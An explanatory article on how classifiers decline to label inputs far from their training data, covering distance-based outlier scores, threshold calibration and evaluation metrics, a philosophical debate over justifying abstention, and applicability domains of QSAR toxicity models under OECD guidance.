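# Outlier abstention: when a classifier should decline an input far from its training data

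## What it means to decline an outlier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, using patterns it learned from correctly labeled examples. Most classifiers can only output labels from the list, so one that sorts photographs into four dog breeds will assign one of those breeds to a photograph of a cat. An abstaining classifier can also decline to choose a label, and a person or another program can then handle the input.

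Outlier abstention means declining to classify an input because it is too unlike the training data. It is also called novelty rejection or distance rejection. The classifier computes an outlier score, which is higher the less the input resembles the training data, and abstains when the score exceeds a threshold. The main difficulties are measuring resemblance and choosing the threshold.

Researchers classify inputs by origin. An ordinary (or "in-distribution") input comes from the same distribution as the training data, which means roughly that the same process produced it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. A program can't observe an input's origin, so it has to use the input's position relative to the training data. Ordinary inputs usually lie near the training data and OOD inputs usually lie far from it. But an ordinary tumour can have such rare measurements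 that it lies far from every recorded case, and an OOD input can lie among the recorded cases. Researchers also distinguish near outliers from far outliers. For a classifier of dog breeds, a dog of an unlisted breed is a near outlier, and a page of text is a far outlier.

### Outliers and ambiguous inputs

Schuster (2025), in *Abstaining machine learning*, explains the idea with a classifier that labels breast tumours benign or malignant. The classifier uses two measurements, the smallest perimeter of a cell nucleus and the proportion of concave points on its outline, so each tumour is a point on a plane. One training example might have a perimeter of 152 micrometres, a concave proportion of 0.17 and the label "malignant". Training finds a line that separates the malignant points from the benign ones with as few mistakes as possible.

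A classifier may decline to label a new tumour for two reasons. If the tumour lies where benign and malignant training points mix, both labels fit it about equally well, and declining to label it is called ambiguity abstention. If it lies far from training points of either kind, declining is called outlier abstention. The same distinction applies to the dog classifier, whose labels are Husky, Labrador, Dachshund and Retriever. A dog with the size of a retriever and the coat colour of a Labrador is ambiguous, and a cat is an outlier.

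Schuster gives two reasons to decline an outlier. The first is that the correct label may not be among the options, as when a classifier of four dog breeds is given a photograph of a cat. The second is that the correct label may be available but the prediction unreliable. If every training photograph was taken in summer, for example, a husky in snow may lie far from all of them. The classifier has not learned what huskies look like in snow, though its prediction may still be correct. A distance score alone does not distinguish these two cases, even though the classifier needs a new label to handle the cat and only winter photographs to handle the husky.

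She also points out that detecting an outlier typically requires only the positions of the training points, while detecting an ambiguous input requires their labels too. Some outlier scores also use labels, as later examples will show.

Abstention on ambiguous inputs was studied before abstention on outliers. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for it in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose that a wrong label carries a penalty of 1, a right label carries none and an abstention carries a penalty of c. If the likeliest label has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so abstaining is better whenever p is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the classifier should answer only when p is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), which concerns methods that avoid estimating p, notes that once p is known to exceed 0.8, it makes no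 difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

Chow's rule does not catch outliers, because the probabilities it compares always add up to one over the listed labels. For example, a measurement might follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 in class A and on 9 in class B, with both classes equally common. A reading of 5 gives each class a probability of 0.5, and the rule abstains. A reading of 20 lies far outside both classes, but it is so much more likely under B than under A that the probability of B is practically 1, and the rule assigns it to B.

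Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, credit Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson with the first remedy, in 1993. Dubuisson and Masson put a threshold on the mixture density, which is the density of inputs at a given point with all classes taken together:

f(x) = P(A) · f(x | A) + P(B) · f(x | B)

In the bell-curve example, the mixture density is about 0.2 at a reading of 1 and about 10⁻²⁷ at a reading of 20, so almost any threshold rejects the reading of 20. An input can also be both ambiguous and an outlier. The density at the ambiguous reading of 5 is 0.00013, so a threshold of 0.001 makes that reading an outlier too.

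Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999) applied both rules to catalytic converters in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*. They had training data from only two converters, a fresh one and one aged up to the emission limit, because ageing more of them on an engine bench would have cost too much. They set the penalty for abstaining at 0.3, so that a label needed a probability above 0.7, and treated any reading with a density below 0.02 as an outlier. Half-aged converters and converters in worse condition than the aged one then both count as outliers, although a mechanic would want to treat them very differently. They therefore marked out two regions in advance, one between the reference groups for converters that are probably still good and one beyond the aged group for those that are worse. They gave no false-alarm rates and wrote that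 these would need further tests.

### Why an input may lie far from the training data

Measurement error is the simplest cause of an outlier. If a technician enters a perimeter of 152 micrometres as 1,520, the record lies far from every real tumour, and measuring again fixes the error. Somebody alters an adversarial input on purpose to make the classifier fail, and the alteration may move it away from the training data. The training set may also have been too narrow, as with the summer photographs. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) cite a medical example in which a rejector withholds predictions for patients younger than those in the training data.

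Unlike a narrow training set, a training set affected by drift may have covered everything there was to cover when it was collected. The world changed afterwards, for example because a hospital bought a new scanner or a machine developed a fault that nobody had seen before. Drift tends to produce more outliers over time, so a rising share of rejected inputs can serve as a warning. The score for a single rejected input is the same whatever the cause, so somebody has to look at the input to find out which remedy applies. If the training set proves too narrow, the rejected inputs are candidates for retraining.

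### Three distances and an example

The simplest measure of how far apart two points are is the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Three common outlier scores are based on it.

- The centroid distance is the distance from the input to the average of the training points.
- The sphere distance is the distance from the input to the centre of the data sphere, the smallest ball that contains all, or nearly all, of the training points. An input outside the ball is an outlier.
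- The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the input to the closest training point, or to the k-th closest. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) describes a similar score, the smallest distance, for classifiers that represent each class by a few typical points.

These scores can disagree even with only eight training points. Suppose four points form a square on the left, at (0,0), (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2), and the other four form a square on the right, at (8,0), (10,0), (8,2) and (10,2). Their centroid is (5,1). The smallest ball containing them, which is a circle in two dimensions, has the same centre, and its radius is the distance to the outer corners, √(5² + 1²) ≈ 5.10. Each training point is 2 away from its nearest neighbour. Let the threshold be 5.10 for the centroid and sphere scores, and 2 for the nearest-neighbour score.

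| Training data | Input | Distance to centroid | Distance to sphere's centre | Distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight points | (5,1) | 0, accept | 0, accept | 3.16, reject |
| Eight points | (11,1) | 6, reject | 6, reject | 1.41, accept |
| Left-hand points nine times each | (−3,1) | 4.8, accept | 8, reject | 3.16, reject |

The point (5,1) is the average of the training data, but it lies in a gap with no data. This can happen when the training set consists of separate groups, and a ball around all the groups also encloses the gap. The point (11,1) lies just outside the right-hand square, so it has close neighbours, but it is further from the average than any training point is.

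In the third row of the table, each left-hand point appears nine times in the training set, as might happen if one class were much easier to collect than the other. With 36 points on the left and 4 on the right, the centroid moves to (1.8,1). The new threshold for the centroid score is 8.26, the distance from the centroid to the furthest training points, (10,0) and (10,2). The sphere does not move, because duplicating points does not change the outer edge of the data. The input (−3,1) is 4.8 from the new centroid, well within the threshold, but it is 8 from the centre of the sphere and outside it. Because the centroid is on the left, a threshold large enough to include the right-hand points also includes a large empty region to the left of the data.

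The sphere has the opposite weakness. It ignores how many points lie where, and a single bad record can stretch it. If the point (30,1) is added to the original eight, the centre shifts from (5,1) to about (15,1) and the radius grows from 5.10 to 15.02. The sphere then contains (20,1), which is 10 away from the nearest training point. Requiring the sphere to contain only "nearly all" of the data helps because it can then leave out a few extreme records. The nearest-neighbour score is less affected, but it too would accept any input within 2 of the bad record. Using the second-closest training point fixes this, because the second-closest point to an input near (30,1) is about 20 away. However, the nearest-neighbour score requires the program to keep and search the training points, whereas the centroid and the sphere each need only a centre and a threshold.

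If the two squares are different classes, a developer can also compute a centroid for each, (1,1) and (9,1), and score an input by its distance to the closer one. Every training point is 1.41 from its own centroid, while (5,1) is 4 from both, so this score can identify (5,1) as an outlier. It is one of the outlier scores that need labels.

The distance also depends on the units of measurement. In the tumour example, the perimeter can reach 150 micrometres or more, while the concave proportion ranges only from 0 to 1, so a one-micrometre difference in perimeter adds as much to the Euclidean distance as the largest possible difference in concave proportion. Developers therefore rescale the measurements first, or use the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales by how widely the data spread in each direction. For photographs, the distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of resemblance, so researchers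 usually measure distance in feature space, using the internal numbers that a trained network computes from each input.

### The threshold and its errors

A classifier that uses a threshold can make two kinds of error. It can reject an ordinary input, which is a false alarm, or accept an outlier. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier rejects. Raising the threshold reduces this rate but lets more outliers through.

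The thresholds in the eight-point example come from the training points and reject none of them. They may still reject some new ordinary inputs, which will fall just outside the region the training points fill. Developers therefore usually set the threshold with a calibration set of ordinary examples held out from training. To accept 95% of ordinary inputs, a developer scores 1,000 calibration examples and sets the threshold at the 950th lowest score. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the equivalent procedure for confidence scores and warn that scores on the training set may be overfitted. With a small correction to the count, the calibration method can guarantee an average false-alarm rate.

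Researchers use AUROC to compare outlier scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random ordinary input, so an uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. FPR95, or "false positive rate at 95%", is the share of outliers that a classifier accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs; lower is better. Ordinary inputs count as the positives here, so a "false positive" is an accepted outlier, not a false alarm.

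Suppose that twenty ordinary inputs have the scores 1 to 20 and four outliers have the scores 10.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. Pairing each outlier with each ordinary input gives 80 pairs. The outlier has the higher score in 10 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 68 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. A threshold of 19 accepts 19 of the 20 ordinary inputs but also the outliers at 10.5 and 18.5, so the FPR95 is 50% despite the fairly high AUROC.

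Coverage is the share of all inputs on which the classifier makes a prediction, and it depends on how common outliers are. With the same error rates, 5% false alarms and half the outliers accepted, a classifier that receives 1,000 inputs, 100 of them outliers, rejects 45 ordinary inputs and 50 outliers, so coverage is 90.5%. If only 10 of the 1,000 are outliers, it rejects about 50 ordinary inputs and 5 outliers. Coverage rises to about 94.5%, but whoever reviews the rejected cases now finds about ten false alarms for every real outlier. AUROC and FPR95 are identical in both situations.

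These measures also leave out whether the predictions were right. For that, Ruggieri and Pugnana define the selective risk, the average loss on the inputs that the classifier accepts:

selective risk = E[loss × g] / E[g]

where g is 1 for an accepted input and 0 for a rejected one, so that E[g] is the coverage. A rejector can have an excellent AUROC and still leave the selective risk where it was, for instance if the classifier's mistakes all fall on ambiguous inputs in the middle of the training data.

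### Where the rejector sits

The part of the system that decides whether to abstain is called the rejector, and the part that chooses a label is called the predictor. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2024) surveys the ways of combining them, and Schuster relates her scheme to an earlier version of that survey.

A rejector placed before the predictor uses only the input. If it rejects the input, the predictor doesn't run. The survey calls this a separated rejector. It suits outliers because an input's distance to the training data does not depend on the prediction. A developer can add one to an existing classifier without retraining it. According to Le Capitaine and Frélicot, the earliest rules that dealt with both outliers and ambiguity tested for outliers separately, before testing for ambiguity.

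A rejector placed after the predictor, which the survey calls dependent, receives the label and a measure of confidence, and suppresses the label if the confidence is too low. This placement suits ambiguity, which concerns how the input relates to the trained model, but it can also be used to detect outliers. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a 2018 method by Liang, Li and Srikant that slightly alters the input and rescales the network's output scores, which pushes the scores of ordinary and OOD inputs further apart. Rejection based on distance in feature space falls somewhere between the two placements, because the network has to process the input before the distance can be measured.

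In the remaining design, which Schuster calls merged, a single model both predicts and rejects, and it learns abstention as an extra output. One way to teach it is to label some training examples "abstain", such as cats, bulldogs and blurred photographs for the dog classifier. The labelling takes time, and the developer must know in advance what the outliers will look like. The alternative is to leave the training data unchanged and change the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. The penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one and something in between, say 0.2, for abstaining. The abstention penalty is Chow's cost again, now built into training, and the same limit applies. With m equally treated labels, it must stay below 1 − 1/m, or the expected penalty for a random guess will be no higher than the penalty for abstaining. The limit is 0.5 for two labels and 0.75 for four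 dog breeds.

Schuster prefers merged systems on philosophical grounds. A person who suspends judgment on a dog's breed is responding to the question of what breed it is. An attached rejector instead assesses whether an answer would be certain enough, and if it comes after the predictor, the original question has already been answered. Merged systems also learn when to abstain, which Schuster counts as a minimal form of autonomy, whereas a programmer usually writes an attached rejector's rule by hand. She also distinguishes between merged systems by how they are trained. Training with "abstain" labels makes abstention one more possible answer, much as a person may conclude that a question has no determinate answer. When training instead uses a penalty for abstaining, the system is more like someone who thinks there is an answer but cannot tell which it is.

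Her last argument is that merged systems can explain their abstentions. It draws on 2019 experiments by Thulasidasan and colleagues, in which no image was labelled "abstain". In one run, they gave 10% of the training images random labels and put a smudge on each of those. The trained network abstained on smudged images, and a heat map of the regions that had influenced the output highlighted the smudge. In another run, they randomised the labels of all the monkey images without adding a smudge, and the heat map highlighted the features of monkeys.

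For outliers, though, these results are weak support. The network in both experiments learned to abstain on a kind of image that was present in the training data with unreliable labels, whereas an outlier is by definition a kind of image that was absent. A training loss with a penalty for abstention is computed only at the training points, so it does not penalise confident answers far away from them. In Schuster's sketch of the trained tumour classifier, the abstention region is a band between the benign and malignant areas. A tumour far out on the malignant side, unlike any in the records, is outside the band and receives the label "malignant". Her case for merged systems therefore mainly concerns ambiguity. She says as much when discussing explanation, where she sets outliers aside because the explanation "far from the training data" is always available and not very informative. It may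 be a little more useful than she suggests, because a nearest-neighbour rejector can also display the closest training example, and a pathologist who sees it next to the new tumour may well recognise what is odd about the new one.

### Is being an outlier a reason to abstain?

Schuster also discusses the reasons for abstaining, using a distinction the philosopher Alexandra Zinke drew in 2021 between two ways of justifying suspended judgment. The justification is positive when there is a reason in favor of suspending judgment. For example, a cup's being on the borderline between blue and green is a reason to suspend judgment on whether it is blue, and a lottery's fairness is a reason to suspend judgment on whether a given ticket will win. The justification is privative when suspending judgment is the only option left because there is too little evidence for either belief or disbelief. This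 can happen when there is hardly any evidence or when the evidence on each side is about equal.

Schuster treats abstention on ambiguous inputs as privative, meaning that the classifier abstains because no label wins. Some features of a photograph support one breed and some another, but none supports abstention itself. She argues that an outlier is different because being an outlier is itself positive evidence for abstaining. She finds this clearest in rejectors placed before the predictor, which decide to abstain before any label is considered.

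Her examples fit the opposite assignment at least as well. She illustrates positive justification with two cases of ambiguity. The cup between blue and green is like an input on the border between two classes, and the lottery is like a region where chance decides the label. She lists having hardly any evidence for or against a label under privative justification, and that describes an outlier well.

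The formal treatment by Le Capitaine and Frélicot also defines an outlier by a lack, as an input for which no class has good support. Each class gets a value between 0 and 1 that falls with the squared distance d² from the input to the typical point of the class, for example α / (α + d²), where α is a constant. The values need not add up to one. With α = 2 and the two class centroids of the earlier example, the point (5,1) gets 2 / (2 + 16) = 0.11 for each class, while an input in a region where classes overlap might get 0.8 for each. Under Chow's rule, the probability would be 0.5 for each label in both cases, but these values distinguish the outlier from the overlapping input.

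A better defence of the claim treats distance as evidence about the classifier rather than the tumour, but the same reasoning applies to ambiguity. A developer can establish, without considering any label, that a classifier has no record in some region, and this is a reason to withhold its answer there. A developer can also establish that half the tumours in a certain strip are malignant and half benign, which is equally a reason to withhold an answer. If the first fact counts as a positive reason, so does the second. The rejector's position does not separate the two cases either, because the engineer chooses it and outlier detection also works after the prediction.

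The claim does hold for one of the two reasons for refusing an outlier. With the cat, every label on the list is false, which is a positive reason to choose none of them. With the husky in snow, one label is true but the classifier lacks grounds for picking it. An outlier score is high in both cases, so it cannot confirm that every label is false, which is the fact the positive reason depends on.

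It is more useful to distinguish the two kinds of abstention by what would make them unnecessary. Ruggieri and Pugnana connect outliers with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. They connect ambiguity with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and can't be reduced with more data of the same kind. Adding winter photographs to the training data would let the classifier label the husky. Another thousand tumours with the same two measurements would leave the overlapping strip as mixed as before, though a third measurement might separate the tumours in it. The cat instead requires a longer list of labels or a person to handle it.

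## Chemical toxicity models and the molecules they may judge

Laboratories cannot test every chemical for every kind of harm, so companies and regulators also use programs that predict toxicity from molecular structure, called quantitative structure-activity relationship models, or QSARs. Many QSARs predict the result of the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a chemical and looks for mutations. A QSAR learns from molecules that laboratories have already tested, and it may return a label for a molecule unlike any of them. Regulators therefore expect its developer to state an applicability domain, the range of molecules for which people may rely on its predictions. If the developer defines the domain by an outlier score and a threshold, withholding predictions for molecules outside the domain is outlier abstention.

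### How a molecule becomes a list of numbers

A chemist usually enters a molecule as a line of text in the SMILES notation, in which CCO stands for ethanol. Software then computes the molecule's descriptors, the numbers from which the model makes its prediction. Some descriptors are physical or chemical properties, such as weight or solubility in water. Others record whether, or how often, each substructure on a list occurs in the molecule. The MACCS keys are a standard list of 166 substructures. The molecule becomes a point in a space with one dimension per descriptor, so a program can measure its distance to the training molecules.

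Properties on different scales need rescaling first. In *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017) subtracted each property's mean and divided by its standard deviation.

For substructures, chemists often replace Euclidean distance with Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of substructures that two molecules share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Two small molecules with five substructures each, one of them shared, have a similarity of 1/9, or 0.11. Two large molecules with 40 each, 36 of them shared, have a similarity of 36/44, or 0.82. But if each descriptor is 1 when a substructure is present and 0 when it is absent, both pairs differ in eight descriptors and have the same Euclidean distance, √8 ≈ 2.83. Tanimoto similarity ignores the substructures that both molecules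 lack, which for small molecules are most of the list.

### What the OECD asks for

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly industrialised countries, agreed on principles for validating QSARs in 2004. As the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) restates them, a model for regulatory use should come with five things:

1. a defined endpoint, which is the measurable property that the model predicts
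2. an unambiguous algorithm, so that other people can reproduce the predictions
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. suitable measures of how well the model fits its own data and predicts new data
5. an explanation of the mechanism, if possible

The OECD defines a model's applicability domain as the range of structures and responses within which the model reaches a given reliability. Distance to the training data is one way to estimate that reliability. The OECD prescribes no particular method, because several are valid. It also notes that a narrower domain generally comes with higher measured performance. A developer can therefore raise a model's reported accuracy by excluding more molecules, so an accuracy figure means little without the share of molecules the model covers.

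The 2023 framework adds principles for judging single predictions, because regulators had found that a valid model could still produce unacceptable predictions. The input must be correct, the molecule must be inside the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulatory decision. The assessor rates the uncertainty of each of these four points as low, medium or high.

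The reliability check covers some things that a domain definition may omit. The assessor considers whether the molecule falls in a sparse part of the training data, and how well the model predicts similar molecules with known test results. Similar molecules from outside the training set are more informative, because the model has not already learned their labels. The assessor also looks for substructures absent from the training data. These matter most when a model that works by recognising harmful substructures finds none, since the molecule may contain a harmful one that is missing from the model's list.

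In 2024 the second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* added a reporting form for results that combine several predictions. In Britain, the Committee on Mutagenicity's *COM guidance statement (G11)* (2026) applies the OECD's principles to genotoxicity (damage to genetic material) and adds advice on molecules outside the domain.

### Leverage

Leverage is an outlier score from linear regression. Let x be the list of a molecule's descriptors with a 1 in front for the intercept, and let X be the table with one such row for each of the n training molecules. The leverage of the molecule is

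h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x

The mark ′ means that rows and columns are swapped. If the table has p columns, counting the intercept, the average leverage of the n training molecules is p/n. Chemists commonly set the warning level at 3p/n, three times the average.

This formula is a centroid distance in disguise. Let z be the descriptors without the leading 1, and z̄ their averages over the training set. Subtracting the averages from every row leaves the leverage unchanged, because a regression with an intercept makes the same predictions either way. After the subtraction each descriptor column adds up to zero, so X′X splits into two separate blocks. One block is the number n, which belongs to the intercept. The other is (n − 1)S, where S is the covariance matrix, a table of how widely the descriptors spread and how they vary together. Inverting each block on its own gives

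h = 1/n + (z − z̄)′S⁻¹(z − z̄) / (n − 1) = 1/n + D²/(n − 1)

where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the molecule to the centroid. Leverage and Mahalanobis distance therefore always rank molecules in the same order.

A model with 100 training molecules and four descriptors has p = 5, counting the intercept, so its warning level is 3 × 5/100 = 0.15. Solving for the distance gives D² = 99 × (0.15 − 0.01) = 13.86, so D is about 3.7. The model's user should therefore distrust a prediction for any molecule more than about 3.7 standard deviations from the centroid, measured in the molecule's direction.

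Because its factor of 3 is fixed, this rule becomes far more lenient as the number of descriptors grows. If the descriptors in the example follow bell curves, about 1.3% of new ordinary molecules exceed the warning level. In a large training set with k descriptors, the level corresponds to a D² of about 3k + 2, while the average D² is about k. The rule then rejects about 2.5% of ordinary molecules when there is one descriptor and about three in a million when there are twenty.

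The rule fails when there are very many descriptors. One of the data sets that Klingspohn and colleagues used has 435 molecules. With 166 substructure descriptors and an intercept, its warning level would be 3 × 167/435 = 1.15, but the leverage of a training molecule cannot exceed 1. If X has more columns than there are molecules, X′X has no inverse and the leverage is undefined.

Leverage has a statistical meaning that other distances lack. If the linear model is correct, the standard error of a prediction for a new molecule is proportional to √(1 + h). In the example, this factor is 1.072 at the warning level and 1.005 at the centroid, so the standard error is only about 7% larger at the warning level. The greater danger is that the linear relationship fails far from the data, which leverage can't measure. Leverage is also lowest at the centroid even when no molecules lie there, as in the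 gap of the eight-point example.

### Distance to the nearest training molecules

Nearest-neighbour distances do detect such gaps. Klingspohn and colleagues tested three measures based on the five training molecules nearest to a new molecule. The first is the distance to the fifth nearest, and the second is the average distance to all five. The third is the length of the average of five arrows, each drawn from the new molecule to one neighbour. If the neighbours surround the molecule, the arrows largely cancel out, but if the neighbours all lie on one side, the average arrow stays long. A long average arrow therefore suggests that the model is extrapolating beyond its data.

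A common threshold for such distances comes from the chemist Alexander Tropsha and colleagues. The developer finds the distances from each training molecule to its nearest neighbours in the training set, and takes their mean ȳ and standard deviation σ. The threshold is

ȳ + Zσ

where Z is a number that the developer picks. *Novel Antischistosomal Drug Targets*, a 2025 paper on drugs against a parasitic worm, uses this formula with five neighbours. Its authors describe comparing a new molecule's distance to its single nearest neighbour with a threshold that comes from the average over five. Since the nearest neighbour is never further away than the average of the nearest five, this comparison is more lenient than comparing like with like.

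The formula does not determine Z. If the neighbour distances followed a bell curve, a Z of 0.5 would reject 31% of ordinary molecules, a Z of 1 would reject 16% and a Z of 3 would reject 0.1%. Distances in chemical data need not follow a bell curve, because a few molecules may be very isolated. If nine of ten training molecules have their nearest neighbour at distance 1 and the tenth has its nearest neighbour at distance 11, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 3. A Z of 0.5 then gives a threshold of 3.5, which is three and a half times the typical distance because of one isolated molecule. The same Z can therefore be strict for one data set and loose for another.

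Klingspohn and colleagues list alternatives with a clearer meaning. A developer can choose the threshold that rejects a fixed percentage of the training molecules, or the one that gives a desired accuracy on the molecules that remain. They can also find the score at which the error rate rises above an acceptable level and reject every molecule with a higher score. The last two methods need test molecules with known labels, and they work only if the error rate rises with the score.

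### The data sphere and its penalty

The data sphere of the previous section had to contain every training point, so one bad record could stretch it. In *Support Vector Data Description*, Tax and Duin (2004) allow points to lie outside the sphere at a price. Their method chooses a centre a and a radius R that

minimise R² + C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training point xᵢ

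The quantity ξᵢ is zero for a point inside the sphere. For a point outside, it is the amount by which the point's squared distance to the centre exceeds R². The developer chooses C, the penalty per unit of excess.

The value of C limits how many training points can lie outside the sphere. If m points lie outside, increasing R² by a small amount δ adds δ to the first term and subtracts mCδ from the penalties, so a larger sphere is better whenever m is greater than 1/C. At the best radius, therefore, at most 1/C points lie outside. With 1,000 training molecules and C = 0.02, that is at most 50 molecules, or 5%.

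In *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, Chang, Lee and Lin worked out what happens at extreme values of C. If C is greater than 1, leaving even one point outside raises the objective more than enlarging the sphere to include it, so the solution is the smallest sphere around all the data. If C is less than 1/n, shrinking the sphere always lowers the objective. The radius falls to zero, the centre moves to the centroid, and every molecule not exactly at the centroid counts as an outlier. The original derivation did not cover this second case, which some users of the software maintained by Chang and colleagues encountered.

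A training point outside the sphere still affects the sphere's position. For example, thirteen training molecules might have a single descriptor, equal to 0 for six, 10 for six and, because of a typing error, 30 for the last. In one dimension the sphere is an interval.

| C | Accepted values | Is the wrong record inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0 to 30 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0 to 24 | No |
| 0.2 | 0 to 12 | No |
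| 0.15 | 0 to 10 | No |
| Below 1/13 | 6.92 only | No |

At C = 0.4 the wrong record is outside the interval, but the interval still extends to 24 because moving the centre towards the record reduces the record's penalty. Only a lower C restores the range of the genuine data. The right C depends on how many records are wrong and by how much, which the developer usually doesn't know.

A sphere is also a poor shape for data that form separate groups or a curved band. Tax and Duin's remedy is a kernel, a function K(x, y) that measures the resemblance between two points. Mathematically, the kernel places every molecule in a new space with more dimensions, and the method fits its sphere there. The program never has to compute the new coordinates, because the squared distance from a molecule x to the centre needs only values of the kernel:

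K(x, x) − 2(α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)) + constant

Training determines the weights αᵢ, which are zero for all training molecules inside the sphere. The program therefore needs to store only the molecules on or outside the boundary, which are often a small part of the data.

The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s²), which is 1 for identical molecules and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, a new molecule scores as an outlier if it has little resemblance to the molecules with positive weights. In the original descriptors, the accepted region can curve inward or split into separate pieces, so it can leave out the gap in the eight-point example. The width s controls how closely the region follows the data. If s is very small, the region shrinks to a small area around each training molecule, and the classifier rejects nearly everything new. A very large s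 makes the region close to an ordinary sphere again. Developers who have examples of outliers can use them to tighten the boundary, as Tax and Duin show. Without such examples, they have to choose s, like Z, largely by judgment.

The one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf and colleagues published in 2001, is closely related to the sphere-based method. It fits a flat boundary in the kernel's space that separates the training points from the origin, with a similar penalty for points on the wrong side. With a Gaussian kernel and matching penalties, the two methods accept the same region. This is because K(x, x) is always 1, so all molecules lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and a flat boundary and a second sphere can both mark off the same round cap on its surface.

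### Where the measures disagree

*A Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship for Human Plasma Protein Binding* applied four domain definitions to the same 42 test molecules. A box around the training data put three molecules outside the domain. A limit on Euclidean distance and a rule with five nearest neighbours each put two outside, and a rule with 25 neighbours put one outside. These numbers are too small to show which definition is best. The paper reports that the distant molecules lay close to the fitted regression line, so the model predicted them well although they were outliers.

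Whether a molecule counts as too far from the training data also depends on the choice of descriptors. *SbD4Skin by EosCloud*, which describes a 2025 model of skin toxicity, uses centroid distance for one set of descriptors and Tanimoto similarity for two others. A molecule with ordinary physical properties but an unusual arrangement of atoms could be within the centroid limit and outside the Tanimoto limit. The centroid threshold is the largest centroid distance among the training molecules, so the most distant one alone determines how far out the model accepts inputs.

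The phrase "out of domain" sometimes refers to a model's uncertainty between classes rather than to distance from the training data. *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition*, a 2025 paper on proteins that pump substances out of cells, gives each molecule a probability of interacting with such a protein and labels it "out-of-domain" if the probability falls between 0.4 and 0.6. This is ambiguity abstention, so a molecule from a new chemical family would count as inside the domain if the model gave it a probability of 0.9. The OECD's definition refers to reliability, so it permits this usage, but a reader who takes "out of domain" to mean "unlike the training data" will misunderstand the result.

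### Distance and error in chemical data

Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues at the drug company Merck reported an early result in favour of distance in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator* (2004). Using 20 of the company's data sets on the biological activity of molecules, they repeatedly held back some molecules, trained a model on the rest and compared the predicted activity with the measured activity. Two of the measures they tried, similarity to the nearest training molecule and the number of neighbours in the training set, were useful guides to the size of the error.

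Klingspohn and colleagues asked a similar question about classifiers and got a much less favourable answer. They tested six types of classifier on ten public data sets of up to 7,747 molecules each. They trained each classifier on four fifths of a data set and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times so that every molecule was tested once. They compared seven distance measures, which they call novelty measures, with the classifier's own class probabilities and related measures of confidence.

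For each measure, they ranked the test molecules from the surest prediction of one class to the surest prediction of the other. They then calculated the AUROC for separating the two chemical classes, such as mutagenic and harmless, rather than for separating outliers from ordinary inputs.

A measure can score high without being useful, because the predicted labels already put most molecules in the correct class. If a classifier correctly labels a fraction a of the first class and a fraction b of the second, a measure that ranks its predictions randomly scores (a + b)/2. A perfect measure, which ranks every wrong prediction as less certain than every right one, scores 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). For a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) on the 6,512 molecules of the Ames data, these fractions were 0.823 and 0.770, so a random ranking scores 0.797 and a perfect one 0.959.

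| Measure, with a random forest | Score on the Ames data | Data sets, of ten, on which it beat random ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.87 | 10 |
| Cosine distance to five nearest | 0.81 | 5 |
| Mean Euclidean distance to five nearest | 0.79 | 4 |
| Mean Tanimoto distance to five nearest | 0.78 | 0 |

Cosine distance compares the directions of two descriptor vectors, regardless of their magnitudes. On the Ames data, the class probability closed about 45% of the gap between random and perfect ordering, while the best distance measure closed about 8%. For each of the six classifiers, every confidence measure had a better average rank than every distance measure.

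Klingspohn and colleagues sorted predictions on the Ames data by class probability and found local error rates below 10% among the most confident 30%. Rejecting the least confident 20% largely avoided regions with error rates above 30%. When they sorted by distance from the training data, the error rate hardly changed, so rejecting the most distant molecules would have reduced coverage with little gain in accuracy.

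Their main explanation is that a molecule can be isolated and still lie far from the boundary between the classes, on the correct side. A distance score flags it anyway because the score uses no labels. They also note that distances become hard to estimate with so many descriptors. On a set of liver-toxicity data, where the classifiers performed badly, no measure, including class probability, usefully separated right predictions from wrong ones.

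The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different kinds of error. Merck's models predicted a number. Suppose a molecule counts as active above 5, its true activity is 7 and the model predicts 9. The numerical error is large, but the label "active" is correct. A model's numerical error can therefore grow with distance from the training data while its labels stay correct, particularly for molecules far from the class boundary.

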